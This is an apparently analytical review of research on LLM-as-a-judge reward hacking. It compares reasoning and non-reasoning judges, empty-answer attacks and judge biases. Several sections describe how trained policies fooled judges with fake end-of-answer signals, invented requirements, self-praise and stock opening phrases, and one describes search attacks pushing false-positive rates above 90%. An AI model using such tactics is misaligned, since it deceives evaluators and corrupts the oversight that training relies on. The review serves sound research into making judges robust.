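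Training against a reasoning judge takes a lot of compute, because the judge writes out its reasoning for every answer the policy produces. A full run took about 120 hours, and by default half of the machines ran only the judge. These compute demands limited the reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters, while the non-reasoning ones went up to 14 billion.

### Without reasoning, every policy ended in exploitation

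Liu and colleagues first trained all three policies against non-reasoning judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Every run ended in severe exploitation. The training judge's scores rose, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores fell. With larger training judges, the reference judge's scores generally peaked higher and fell later, as in Gao and colleagues' size experiments.

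Liu and colleagues tried four KL divergence penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, but the policy still exploited the judge at every weight.

The judges' test results gave little indication of this. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with the reference judge on 738 held-out answers. Fine-tuning had removed most of the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges on this test, so the results alone gave little reason to spend extra compute on reasoning.

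### With reasoning, the reference judge's scores kept rising

Training against reasoning judges gave quite different results from training against non-reasoning judges, although the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, still failed. Policies took longer to earn high scores from it than from the non-reasoning judge of the same size. The reference scores of policies trained against the reasoning judge also peaked higher and fell less afterwards.

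With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores rose along with the training scores, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then much faster. Liu and colleagues suspect that the policies had by then discovered an effective strategy.

The outputs manipulated the judge with false signs that the answer had ended, invented rules or requirements that the answer satisfied, and praise for the answer itself. The refused essay described earlier came from the Llama policy after 1,100 steps against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had exploited both its training judge and the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, so the rising scores from gpt-oss-120b don't show that its answers improved. In the runs with non-reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores had at least revealed the problem.

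The manipulation also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Liu and colleagues ran Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the ArenaHard benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. The requests came from a different source, and GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. On the 250 creative writing requests, the Llama policy scored 89.6% with a correction for style, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 65.2% for Qwen3-32B.

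The Llama policy did less well on the benchmark's 500 hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics problems. It scored 39.1% on them, about the same as Qwen3-32B. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower than the Llama policy on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models, so success at fooling a judge probably depends on the policy as well as the judge.

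Reasoning may still have delayed exploitation. If the steep rise marks the point where manipulation took over, the slow gains of the first 700 steps could reflect better answers. Liu and colleagues don't report reading outputs from that stage, and the reference scores can't show whether the answers improved, because the reference judge had the same weakness.

### Why the reasoning did not catch the manipulation

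In its reasoning about the refused essay, the reference judge treated the platform rule that the policy had invented as genuine, checked the refusal against it, and found that the two matched. These steps were sensible, but they started from a false premise. The judge noted "There's no adversarial content" and gave the answer 9 out of 9. It did so even though its instructions told it to look for answers crafted to win high scores and treat them as very poor, and its developers had trained it with this kind of attack in mind.

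An experiment in mathematics shows a related problem more clearly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies, with their reasoning suppressed, on GSM8K, the word problems that Wang also used. The judge saw the proposed answer but no answer key. The share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the policy's accuracy stayed at 0.20. The final gap between acceptance and accuracy was 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.80 possible at that accuracy.

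Prompts that told the judge to recompute the answer did not solve the problem. Zhou argues that a judge that sees a proposed answer rates how plausible it looks instead of whether it is correct. A "de-anchored" reward, meant to remove that influence, kept the false-positive rate at zero throughout training. Since these models had their reasoning suppressed, the experiment can't show how a judge that reasons at length would have done. It does show that telling a judge to check an answer doesn't guarantee an independent check. The de-anchored reward would be harder to apply to essays, because a request for an essay has many good answers, while a word problem has one correct answer that a judge could work out alone.

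### Which part of the reasoning made the difference

Liu and colleagues then changed the judges one feature at a time. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge before policy training and how the policies' reference scores changed.

| Fine-tuned Qwen3 judge | Agreement | Policies' reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Severe decline |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Similar decline |
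| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | Similar decline |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | Similar decline |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.88 | Decline, more severe than at medium effort |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.94 | Continued rise |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | Continued rise |

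The most informative comparison is between the 8-billion-parameter judge trained without distillation and the 4-billion-parameter judge trained with it. Both reasoned before scoring, and their agreement with the reference judge differed by only 0.05. Policies trained against the larger judge exploited it much as other policies exploited the non-reasoning judges, while those trained against the smaller one earned steadily higher reference scores. Neither size, accuracy, nor the mere presence of reasoning can explain this difference. Unlike the larger judge, the smaller one had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

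With Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, the policies' scores from that judge rose quickly, but their scores from the reference judge showed only limited improvement.

Liu and colleagues used rubrics to try to provide the same guidance with less computation. For each request, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria, which the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge received both in its own training and while it scored the policy. The criteria raised the judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, they raised it from 87.82 to 89.72, slightly above the best reasoning judge in the table. Policies trained against the judge still exploited it. This may be because criteria written from the request alone can't anticipate what a policy will later discover, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

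Three 8-billion-parameter judges each learned from texts that gpt-oss-120b wrote at a different level of reasoning effort (low, medium or high). The high-effort judge wrote about 23 times as much per verdict as the low-effort one. Policies reached high training scores fastest against the low-effort judge and exploited it most severely. The reference judge gave higher scores to policies trained against the medium-effort judge, especially the one that started from Qwen2.5.

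The judges differed in more than how much they reasoned. Liu and colleagues kept only the examples in which gpt-oss-120b reached the same decision at the lower effort as at high effort. This left the low-effort judge with about 125,000 examples, against roughly 165,000 for each of the others. The missing examples were presumably the harder ones. The judges also differed in accuracy. So the experiment supports using higher-effort judges, but it doesn't show how much of their advantage comes from longer reasoning alone.

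### Better reasoning, or more closely shared mistakes?

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential, and that supervising the process can matter more than supervising the final score. This follows if the aim is high scores from gpt-oss-120b. It may not follow if the aim is good answers, because their results could also be explained by a judge copying the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning.

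A judge trained without distillation gives ordinary answers scores similar to gpt-oss-120b's, but it reaches them through its own reasoning, with weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b is less likely to share. A distilled judge has fewer of these unshared weaknesses, so an exploit that works on it is more likely to work on gpt-oss-120b too. The effort results fit this explanation. The low-effort judge copied gpt-oss-120b at low effort, but the reference judge that scored the policies reasoned at high effort, so the low-effort judge resembled it less than the high-effort judge did.

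The reasoning itself may also matter. Careful judges may block the easy tricks, forcing the policy to find one that works on most judges. GPT-4.1's errors fit this explanation better, because the training judges never learned from GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models and may share weaknesses. Gemini-2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, would have been a more independent test. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

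If shared weaknesses explain the result, a developer should check policies with a reference judge that was not used to teach the training judge. If careful reasoning explains it, the developer can expect the remaining exploits to be fewer and harder to find, but also more likely to fool later judges. Under either explanation, a policy exploited a high-effort reasoning judge by the end of training, so the explanations differ on how the judge fails and how visible the failure is.

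### Judges that compare two answers

A judge that compares answers might seem harder to manipulate than one that scores each answer alone, because it always sees a competing answer. Liu and colleagues tested this with judges built on Qwen3-8B. They rewarded each answer by the share of the other answers to the same prompt that it beat. With eight answers per prompt, there were 28 pairs to compare, and training took roughly six times as long as with single scores, so they trained only the Llama policy this way.

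On a fixed test, the reasoning judge made the same choice as the reference judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning judge. The policy trained against the non-reasoning judge severely exploited it. The policy trained against the reasoning judge did very well according to the reference judge, but again by producing manipulative outputs.

Those outputs were even more effective on Arena-Hard-V2. With the correction for style, the policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of every other model in the comparison. Training on a judge's preferences did not make the policy, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, as good as o3 at engineering and mathematics. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake requirements that the policy had invented for the user's, and then marked down the other answer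 for ignoring them.

On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 was instructed to write its own answer first and to correct any mistakes in the two answers it was comparing. Having its own answer did not protect it, probably because it still had to read the manipulative text to compare the two.

### Why two studies ranked the judges in opposite order

Raychev and colleagues also trained Qwen3 judges on labels from a larger model, and then used that model to assess the policies. Much else was different:

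| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Reference judge | Reasons, then scores | Answers "A" or "B" only |
| Training of reasoning judges | Distillation, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Verdict used as reward | Mostly single scores | Comparisons of two stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
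| Better by the reference judge | Reasoning judges | Answer-only judges, in 7 of 8 settings |

The form of the verdict is an unlikely cause, since reasoning judges also came out ahead when Liu and colleagues switched to comparisons.

The task is a more plausible explanation for the reversal. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) tested judges on fixed tests, where no policy adapts to them, and found that reasoning helped when there was something definite to verify, as in mathematics and code. It made little difference for factual recall, and it sometimes did harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations. A short story has little to verify and leaves plenty of room for irrelevant considerations. Yet reasoning judges were also more accurate on human-written stories. If the task explains the reversal, reasoning must do harm only when the stories come from a policy in training.

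The steep rise that Liu and colleagues observed came after step 700. Raychev and colleagues' last ratings came earlier, so their policies might later have found something that fooled both judges. Some of those runs continued, but without ratings on the same scale. The step counts are also hard to compare because the two training methods differ. Run length cannot explain why some policies had already declined against their reasoning judges well before the ratings ended.

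The best candidate explanation is how the reasoning judges were trained. In the story experiments, they were trained with GRPO alone, and their only effective reward was for reaching the right verdict. A bonus for getting a pair right in both orders had no effect, because it multiplied the reward for every correct verdict in a group by the same factor, which GRPO's rescaling cancelled. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges trained in nearly this way, without distillation, were open to exploitation much like non-reasoning ones. The two studies therefore agree on the one recipe they roughly share. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and neither study tested it by changing only the distillation step within the other's setup.

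In the story experiments, before any judge training, policies peaked at 542 Elo points when trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and at 476 against the answer-only judge. Training the judges raised both peaks, but it helped the answer-only judge much more, bringing its peak to 961 compared with 803 for the reasoning judge. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 66-point difference before judge training is weak evidence, but reasoning does not look harmful in itself here.

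In that study, Raychev and colleagues could not really distill the reference judge, because it wrote only a letter, with no reasoning to copy. They did try teaching a 4-billion-parameter judge the reasoning of the original Qwen3-32B, from which they had built the reference judge. The smaller judge's agreement with the reference labels rose only to 64.7%, a much smaller gain than with GRPO, and they do not report training a policy against that judge. In Liu and colleagues' study, the copied reasoning came from the reference judge itself and led directly to the scores that the judges had to predict.

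The lack of distillation explains why those reasoning judges were exploitable, but not why they did worse than answer-only judges. Liu and colleagues found that judges with undistilled reasoning were exploited about as much as judges with no reasoning, which would suggest a tie. The choice of reference judge may explain the difference. In both studies, the judges that did best had learned to imitate the reference judge's entire output. For Raychev and colleagues, that output was a single letter, so answer-only judges imitated all of it. For Liu and colleagues, it was a score with the reasoning behind it, which only distilled judges imitated in full. The closest imitators may have done best because they shared the most errors with the judge that later assessed the policies. This fits the story experiments, where the answer-only advantage mostly disappeared when another model judged, though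 that result was inconclusive. Swapping the reference judges would test this directly, with a reasoning model rating the stories and an answer-only model scoring the Llama policy's outputs.

Supervising a judge's reasoning with people's reasons, rather than another model's, avoids tying the judge to one reference model. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba's Qwen Team and at Fudan and Tsinghua universities, measured how well judges' stated reasons matched people's. Training on verdicts alone made the match worse, so judges increasingly reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Rewarding both the verdict and the reasons reversed the decline, and policies trained with the resulting judge did better on Arena-Hard-V2, by 7% in creative writing. This is encouraging for process supervision. But manipulative outputs had won 89.6% in creative writing on the same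 benchmark, so the higher score does not by itself show that the writing improved.

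## Can a larger judge be easier to fool?

In most of the experiments so far, larger judges trained better policies. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a run that collapsed under a large judge. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has about ten times as many parameters. Unlike the judges in Wang's and Zhou's experiments, this judge had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to decide whether the policy's final answer matched it.

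During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply, despite a small KL penalty. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. About 94% of its responses were the same short heading, introducing reasoning that never followed, and almost all the others were similar opening phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

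### The same empty answers, given to other judges

Zhao and colleagues used ten answers with no content, each of them blank, punctuation or a stock phrase that introduces a solution. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five datasets. They prompted the judges to reply with only yes or no, although o1 still reasons before it replies. An empty answer is never right, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten answers, in per cent.

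| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |

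The first two datasets cover many subjects, and the other three are mathematics, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME).

The gap between larger and smaller judges was widest for Qwen. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted more empty answers than the 7-billion-parameter one on every dataset, and nearly seven times as many on GSM8K. The gap was small for Llama, and on NaturalReasoning the smaller judge accepted more. Both Llama judges accepted more than half of the empty answers on every dataset, so neither looks safe to train against.

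Across models from different developers, general capability seems to make judges harder to fool, but not reliably. The most accurate general-purpose judges in the study, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4, accepted under 1% of the empty answers on the Multi-subject set. But Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more than a quarter of them on the two harder mathematics sets, and o1 did worse than the small Qwen judge on GSM8K. Averaged over all five datasets, Claude Sonnet 4 (12.4%) did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge (12.6%), and only o1 (6.0%) was clearly better.

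All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic marking, still quotes the 2025 rates. Those rates are good evidence that capable judges can have this weakness, but they don't show how common it is in current judges.

### Seven sizes of one model

The table includes only two sizes per model family, too few to show the shape of the trend, so Zhao and colleagues ran the test on seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The false-positive rate was lowest for the smallest model. It rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The pattern was similar on all five datasets.

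The smallest model was a poor judge despite its low rate. On 500 genuine attempts at answering, its verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.10 with people's verdicts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones may reject an empty answer just because it looks different from the correct one. *VerifierBench* (2026) found a similar problem when frontier models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. On one class of tasks, the programs by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the attempts at cheating, but only 23% of the valid solutions.

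Among the larger Qwen models, agreement with people did not predict which judges would accept empty answers. The models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters all had a kappa of 0.88, yet the two larger ones accepted far more empty answers than the 14-billion model. The 7-billion model, which accepted few, had a kappa of 0.80. The agreement test used answers from a model that was attempting the problems, so it could not measure how a judge would treat answers from a model that had stopped attempting them.

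### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges solve the question themselves and compare their own answer with the correct answer in the prompt. If the two match, the judge outputs "yes" regardless of the policy's response. A small judge can't solve the question, so it has to compare the response with the correct answer, as instructed. They call this explanation a preliminary hypothesis, since they noticed Claude Sonnet 4 solving questions this way but seldom saw other models do it.

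A partial test removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the correct answer. The 72-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, and from 51.4% to 4.9% on the Multi-subject set.

These effects are large, but they don't show that the proposed cause is responsible. Without a question, the judge only has to compare two short texts, which may be easier for several reasons. The 7-billion-parameter judge improved too, from 12.8% to 0.7% on GSM8K and from 9.0% to 0.2% on the Multi-subject set. On NaturalReasoning, the large judge still accepted 50.1% of the empty answers without the question, compared with 62.3% with it. It had no question to solve, so there must be at least one other kind of error. Removing the question also won't work for every task, since judging an open-ended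 answer often requires knowing the question.

Another of their experiments is a better test, although they ran it for a different purpose. They told four judges to reason step by step, sampled five verdicts for each answer, and took the majority. If a judge solves the problems itself, it should solve more of them when it can reason. It should therefore accept empty answers more often on problems it can solve, and seldom on those it can't. This table shows the false-positive rate without and then with reasoning and voting, with the three mathematics sets getting harder from left to right.

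| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |

With reasoning, every judge accepted empty answers most often on the easiest problems and least often on the hardest, as the explanation predicts. The pattern was most striking for the small Qwen judge, whose acceptance rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on grade-school problems, which it can presumably solve, but hardly changed on competition problems.

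Without reasoning, the pattern holds only for the large Qwen judge. The Llama judges accepted more than 80% of empty answers to competition problems that they surely could not have solved while giving a one-word reply. They may simply tend to say yes. The explanation therefore fits reasoning judges much better than those that answer immediately. We could settle the matter by checking whether a judge accepts empty answers to exactly the questions it can solve, but the published rates are averages, not results for each problem.

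### Reasoning changes the comparison between sizes

The larger Qwen judge is much easier to fool partly because it has to answer immediately. On the Multi-subject set, reasoning and voting cut its false-positive rate from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised the smaller judge's from 9.0% to 34.6%, which made the larger judge the harder one to fool. Across all five datasets, the larger judge's rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% and the smaller judge's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, so the larger judge was still easier to fool, but by much less.

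Reasoning lowered the Llama judges' rates on every dataset, except for the 70-billion-parameter judge on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the subject, and they advise caution. The experiment also changed reasoning and voting together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Although it reduces occasional mistakes, voting alone would not protect a judge that is usually wrong, because it makes the more common verdict even more common. If a judge accepts an empty answer in 80% of its samples, a majority vote over five samples accepts it about 94% of the time. If the judge accepts it in 30% of samples, the majority vote accepts it about 16% of the time.

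### Training on empty answers

Training removed the weakness almost completely, at least for answers of this kind. Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had marked as correct or incorrect. They added 20,000 examples by having GPT-4o-mini write solutions, keeping only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task without solving any of it, and marking it incorrect. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set. None of the ten test answers appeared in the added examples.

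The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% in the worst case. The smaller judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the same model without fine-tuning, so it was not simply rejecting every answer.

Most of the improvement may have come from ordinary training in judging. A 7-billion-parameter judge that other researchers had trained on only the original 160,000 examples already had an average acceptance rate of 1.1%, although its worst-case rate was 11.5%. The model that marked those examples had also accepted the collapsed policy's headings, but the judge trained on its marks did not have that weakness. The fine-tuned judges also used a slightly different prompt from the general-purpose ones, so training may not account for the whole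 drop.

This may explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. Gao and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned their models to judge before comparing sizes, whereas the judges that did so badly here were general chat models given a judging prompt. Size may help once a model has learned to judge, but matter much less or even do harm before that. The two hardened judges differ too little to test this, and no experiment has compared judges across a range of sizes, before and after the same judge training, while training a policy against them.

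### Ordinary biases and the ones a policy can use

Judges may also favour an answer because of its length, its formatting or its place in the prompt. A policy in training can exploit the first two biases by writing longer answers with more headings. It can't control whether its answer appears first or second, so position bias mostly adds noise, and a developer can cancel much of it by asking the judge for a verdict in both orders.

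Position bias is the bias that shrinks most clearly as judges become more capable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time, and measured how far each judge's rate was from one half. The difference was 0.192 for Qwen3 8B, which chose one of the positions about 69% of the time, and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6.

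The exceptions are large, though. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias, at 0.002, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the highest, at 0.125. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three models built for reasoning would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. They had switched off the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so those models might do better in normal use. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this, finding that position bias eases with model size and longer reasoning, but it studied multiple-choice options and the placement of information in a prompt, not judging.

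A judge's position bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, the same model gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order, and in 794 of them it chose the second summary both times. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict with the order on 8% of pairs in MT-Bench but 25% in JudgeBench, where the questions are harder and one answer is objectively correct. Two stronger judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

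The evidence conflicts on whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers by 9.9 points more than people did, and GPT-4o-mini by 11.3 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less than people did. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the strongest biases in this test but one of the lowest correlations in Norman and colleagues' study.

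The *PRIMEAPE* measure is probably the more useful one here. People tend to prefer somewhat longer answers, so a judge that copied them perfectly should show some correlation with length. Since the correlation was near zero for 21 very different judges, the measure may not be sensitive enough. Norman and colleagues used a single judging prompt and warn against concluding that the bias has gone.

In *PRIMEAPE*, the small judges have less length bias for a policy to exploit, but this may again be a side effect of poor judging. Excluding three judges whose verdicts had little validity raised the average length bias from 4.7 to 6.5 points. A judge whose verdicts are close to random favours neither long answers nor good ones. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* training runs, by contrast, length grew more under the smaller reward model.

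Formatting bias shows even less of a trend. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in markdown with the same content in plain prose and found that the bias varied with the type of content.

Some strong judges also accept answers whose flaws they have identified. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models deliberately falsified definitions. Claude Opus 4.6 often correctly identified what was missing but accepted the definition anyway. It rejected only 48% of definitions with this kind of structural flaw, while every other model rejected at least 87%. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 did clearly better overall, and the study found no reliable trend with size. Because a judge like this can already detect the error, it would need a stricter threshold for accepting answers, and more knowledge wouldn't help much.

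### Preference for its own answers, right and wrong

A judge may also prefer answers that it wrote. This matters for training because the policy and the judge are often versions of the same model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that this preference grew stronger in proportion to how well a model could recognize its own writing. But a strong model is often correct to prefer its own answers, because they are better.

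Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two cases by using questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. These models also preferred their own answers more often, and were mostly right to do so. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time.

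However, when Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against a correct one, it still preferred its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Stronger judges generally did this more often, although the trend was weaker in programming.

Whether the stronger judge is worse therefore depends on whether we count its mistakes across all questions or only on the questions it gets wrong itself. Suppose a strong judge answers 15% of questions wrong and, on those, prefers its own answer to a correct one 86% of the time, while a weak judge answers 60% wrong and prefers its own answer on half of those. (All these figures except the 86% are invented.) The strong judge then wrongly prefers its own answer on about 13% of all questions, and the weak judge on 30%, so the strong judge does less damage overall. But a policy that starts from the same model as the judge will tend to make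 the same errors, and on those questions the strong judge is more likely to prefer the wrong answer.

Much of this may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A judge that gets a question wrong may find a wrong answer convincing whoever gives it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge's preference for its own answer counts as self-preference only to the extent that it exceeds its preference for the replacement:

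$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{prefers own wrong answer}) - P(\text{prefers another model's wrong answer})$$

The control removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured. The conclusion held when the replacements were limited to those that gave the same wrong result as the judge. The apparent self-preference is therefore mostly a failure to judge questions that the judge can't answer. This fits well with the idea that judges solve the problem first, since a judge that has reached a wrong result will probably favour any answer that agrees with it.

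The remaining tenth often grows with model size. On general-knowledge questions, the excess preference rose from 2.8 percentage points for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 10.3 at 7 billion, 12.9 at 14 billion, 17.1 at 32 billion and 19.3 at 72 billion. On open-ended requests, it rose from about zero for the three smallest Qwen models to 11.9 points at 32 billion. The large models make few errors, so their figures rest on few questions, only 50 for the 19.3-point result. The trend also isn't universal. None of the Llama judges showed any excess preference in mathematics, and GPT-4 preferred other models' inferior news summaries to its own.

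*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found no consistent link between size and bias among judges that also process images. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a relatively strong preference for its own outputs and GPT-4o a weak one, while two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were also strongly biased. Qwen-based models tended to favour one another, so judging a model with a different one from the same family may not avoid the problem.

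The effect of reasoning on self-preference is also disputed. Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own errors less when they reasoned first, and least when they had been trained for long reasoning. Using the control, Roytburg and colleagues found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, particularly among Qwen judges. They did not test models trained for long reasoning in this way, so the earlier result for those models still stands, though without the control.

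### A list of tricks and a policy that searches

All of these tests give a judge fixed answers, but in training the answers change in response to the judge, which affects how to interpret the rates.

Zhao and colleagues took the opening phrases on their list of empty answers from the output of a policy trained against Qwen2.5-72B, so they already knew that these phrases fooled that judge. A policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter judge might have settled on other phrases, which the list doesn't contain, so the comparison between the two Qwen judges is less fair than it looks. This can't fully explain the large judge's poor results, because that judge also accepted bare punctuation, and the Llama judges did worse on phrases that nobody had selected for them. The researchers searched a large collection of text for phrases with similar meanings, and several of those fooled GPT-4o too.

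An average over the list is also the wrong summary for a policy that can choose its answer, because it will drift towards whatever works best on its own judge. Over all ten answers and five datasets, o1 accepted 6.0% on average but 37.3% in the worst case. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12.4% on average and 57.7% in the worst case, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 12.6% and 31.0%. The small judge was therefore the most resistant of the three in the worst case.

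Even the worst case matters only relative to the reward the policy gets from its other attempts, as in the invented example. If the judge accepts the best trick 31% of the time, a policy that solves half of the problems would lose reward by using it everywhere. If the judge accepts the trick 90% of the time, as Qwen2.5-72B did, hardly any 7-billion-parameter policy could earn as much by trying to solve the problems. The fixed test can show that an easy exploit would increase the policy's reward, but it can't show that no such exploit exists.

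Zhao and colleagues report no policy trained against the hardened judges, so the near-zero rates show only that these judges resist the attacks in the fixed test. *Checking the Checkers* describes one group that found other attacks by searching judges' own output distributions for short additions, which pushed false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats this as an upper bound, since more realistic additions worked much less often. Reinforcement learning searches less efficiently than an attacker with access to the judge's probabilities, but the policies of Liu and colleagues still found manipulations that no list of empty answers would have included.

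A capable policy may fool a judge without using a trick. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that judges had more trouble spotting wrong answers from stronger models. A strong model carries an early mistake consistently through the rest of its solution, so the result has few visible flaws. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looked at faulty programs that had passed an incomplete set of tests. Three models could readily tell which of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's passes were false. When two frontier models examined their own false passes, they scored between 0.59 and 0.64, only a little above chance. The paper treats this as a reason for further study, not as a result, because it covers only two models and one kind of test.

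## Does the judge's own accuracy matter, or its lead over the policy?

If a stronger model's mistakes are harder for a judge to spot, a better judge may not help a developer much when the policy is improving too. How much it helps depends on whether resistance to exploitation comes from the judge's own accuracy or from its lead over the policy.

In the gap account, exploitation depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy, so a judge that resists exploitation when it is far ahead fails once the policy catches up. Wang traces this view to Kenton and colleagues, who found that a weakened judge was easier to exploit quickly, and to Engels and colleagues, who model oversight with Elo ratings. In the judge account, only the judge's own errors matter. Each judge accepts certain kinds of wrong answer, and a policy finds them at about the same pace whether it is slightly or far behind the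 judge.

If exploitation depends on the judge's lead over the policy, upgrading both models by the same amount should not change it, but upgrading only the policy should increase it. If exploitation depends on the judge's own accuracy, upgrading both models should reduce it, and upgrading only the policy should have no effect. Every successful training run resembles a policy-only upgrade, because the policy improves while the judge stays the same.

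Most experiments can't show whether a judge's own accuracy or its lead over the policy makes it harder to exploit. When several judges train one policy, the most accurate judge also has the largest lead, so both explanations predict the same ranking of judges. When one judge trains several policies, the lead changes while the judge stays the same, but the policies also differ in how fast they learn and how many correct answers they already write, and the result might hold only for that judge. Separating the explanations requires training several policies against each of several judges and including comparisons in which the less accurate judge has the larger lead, because the two explanations predict opposite results there.

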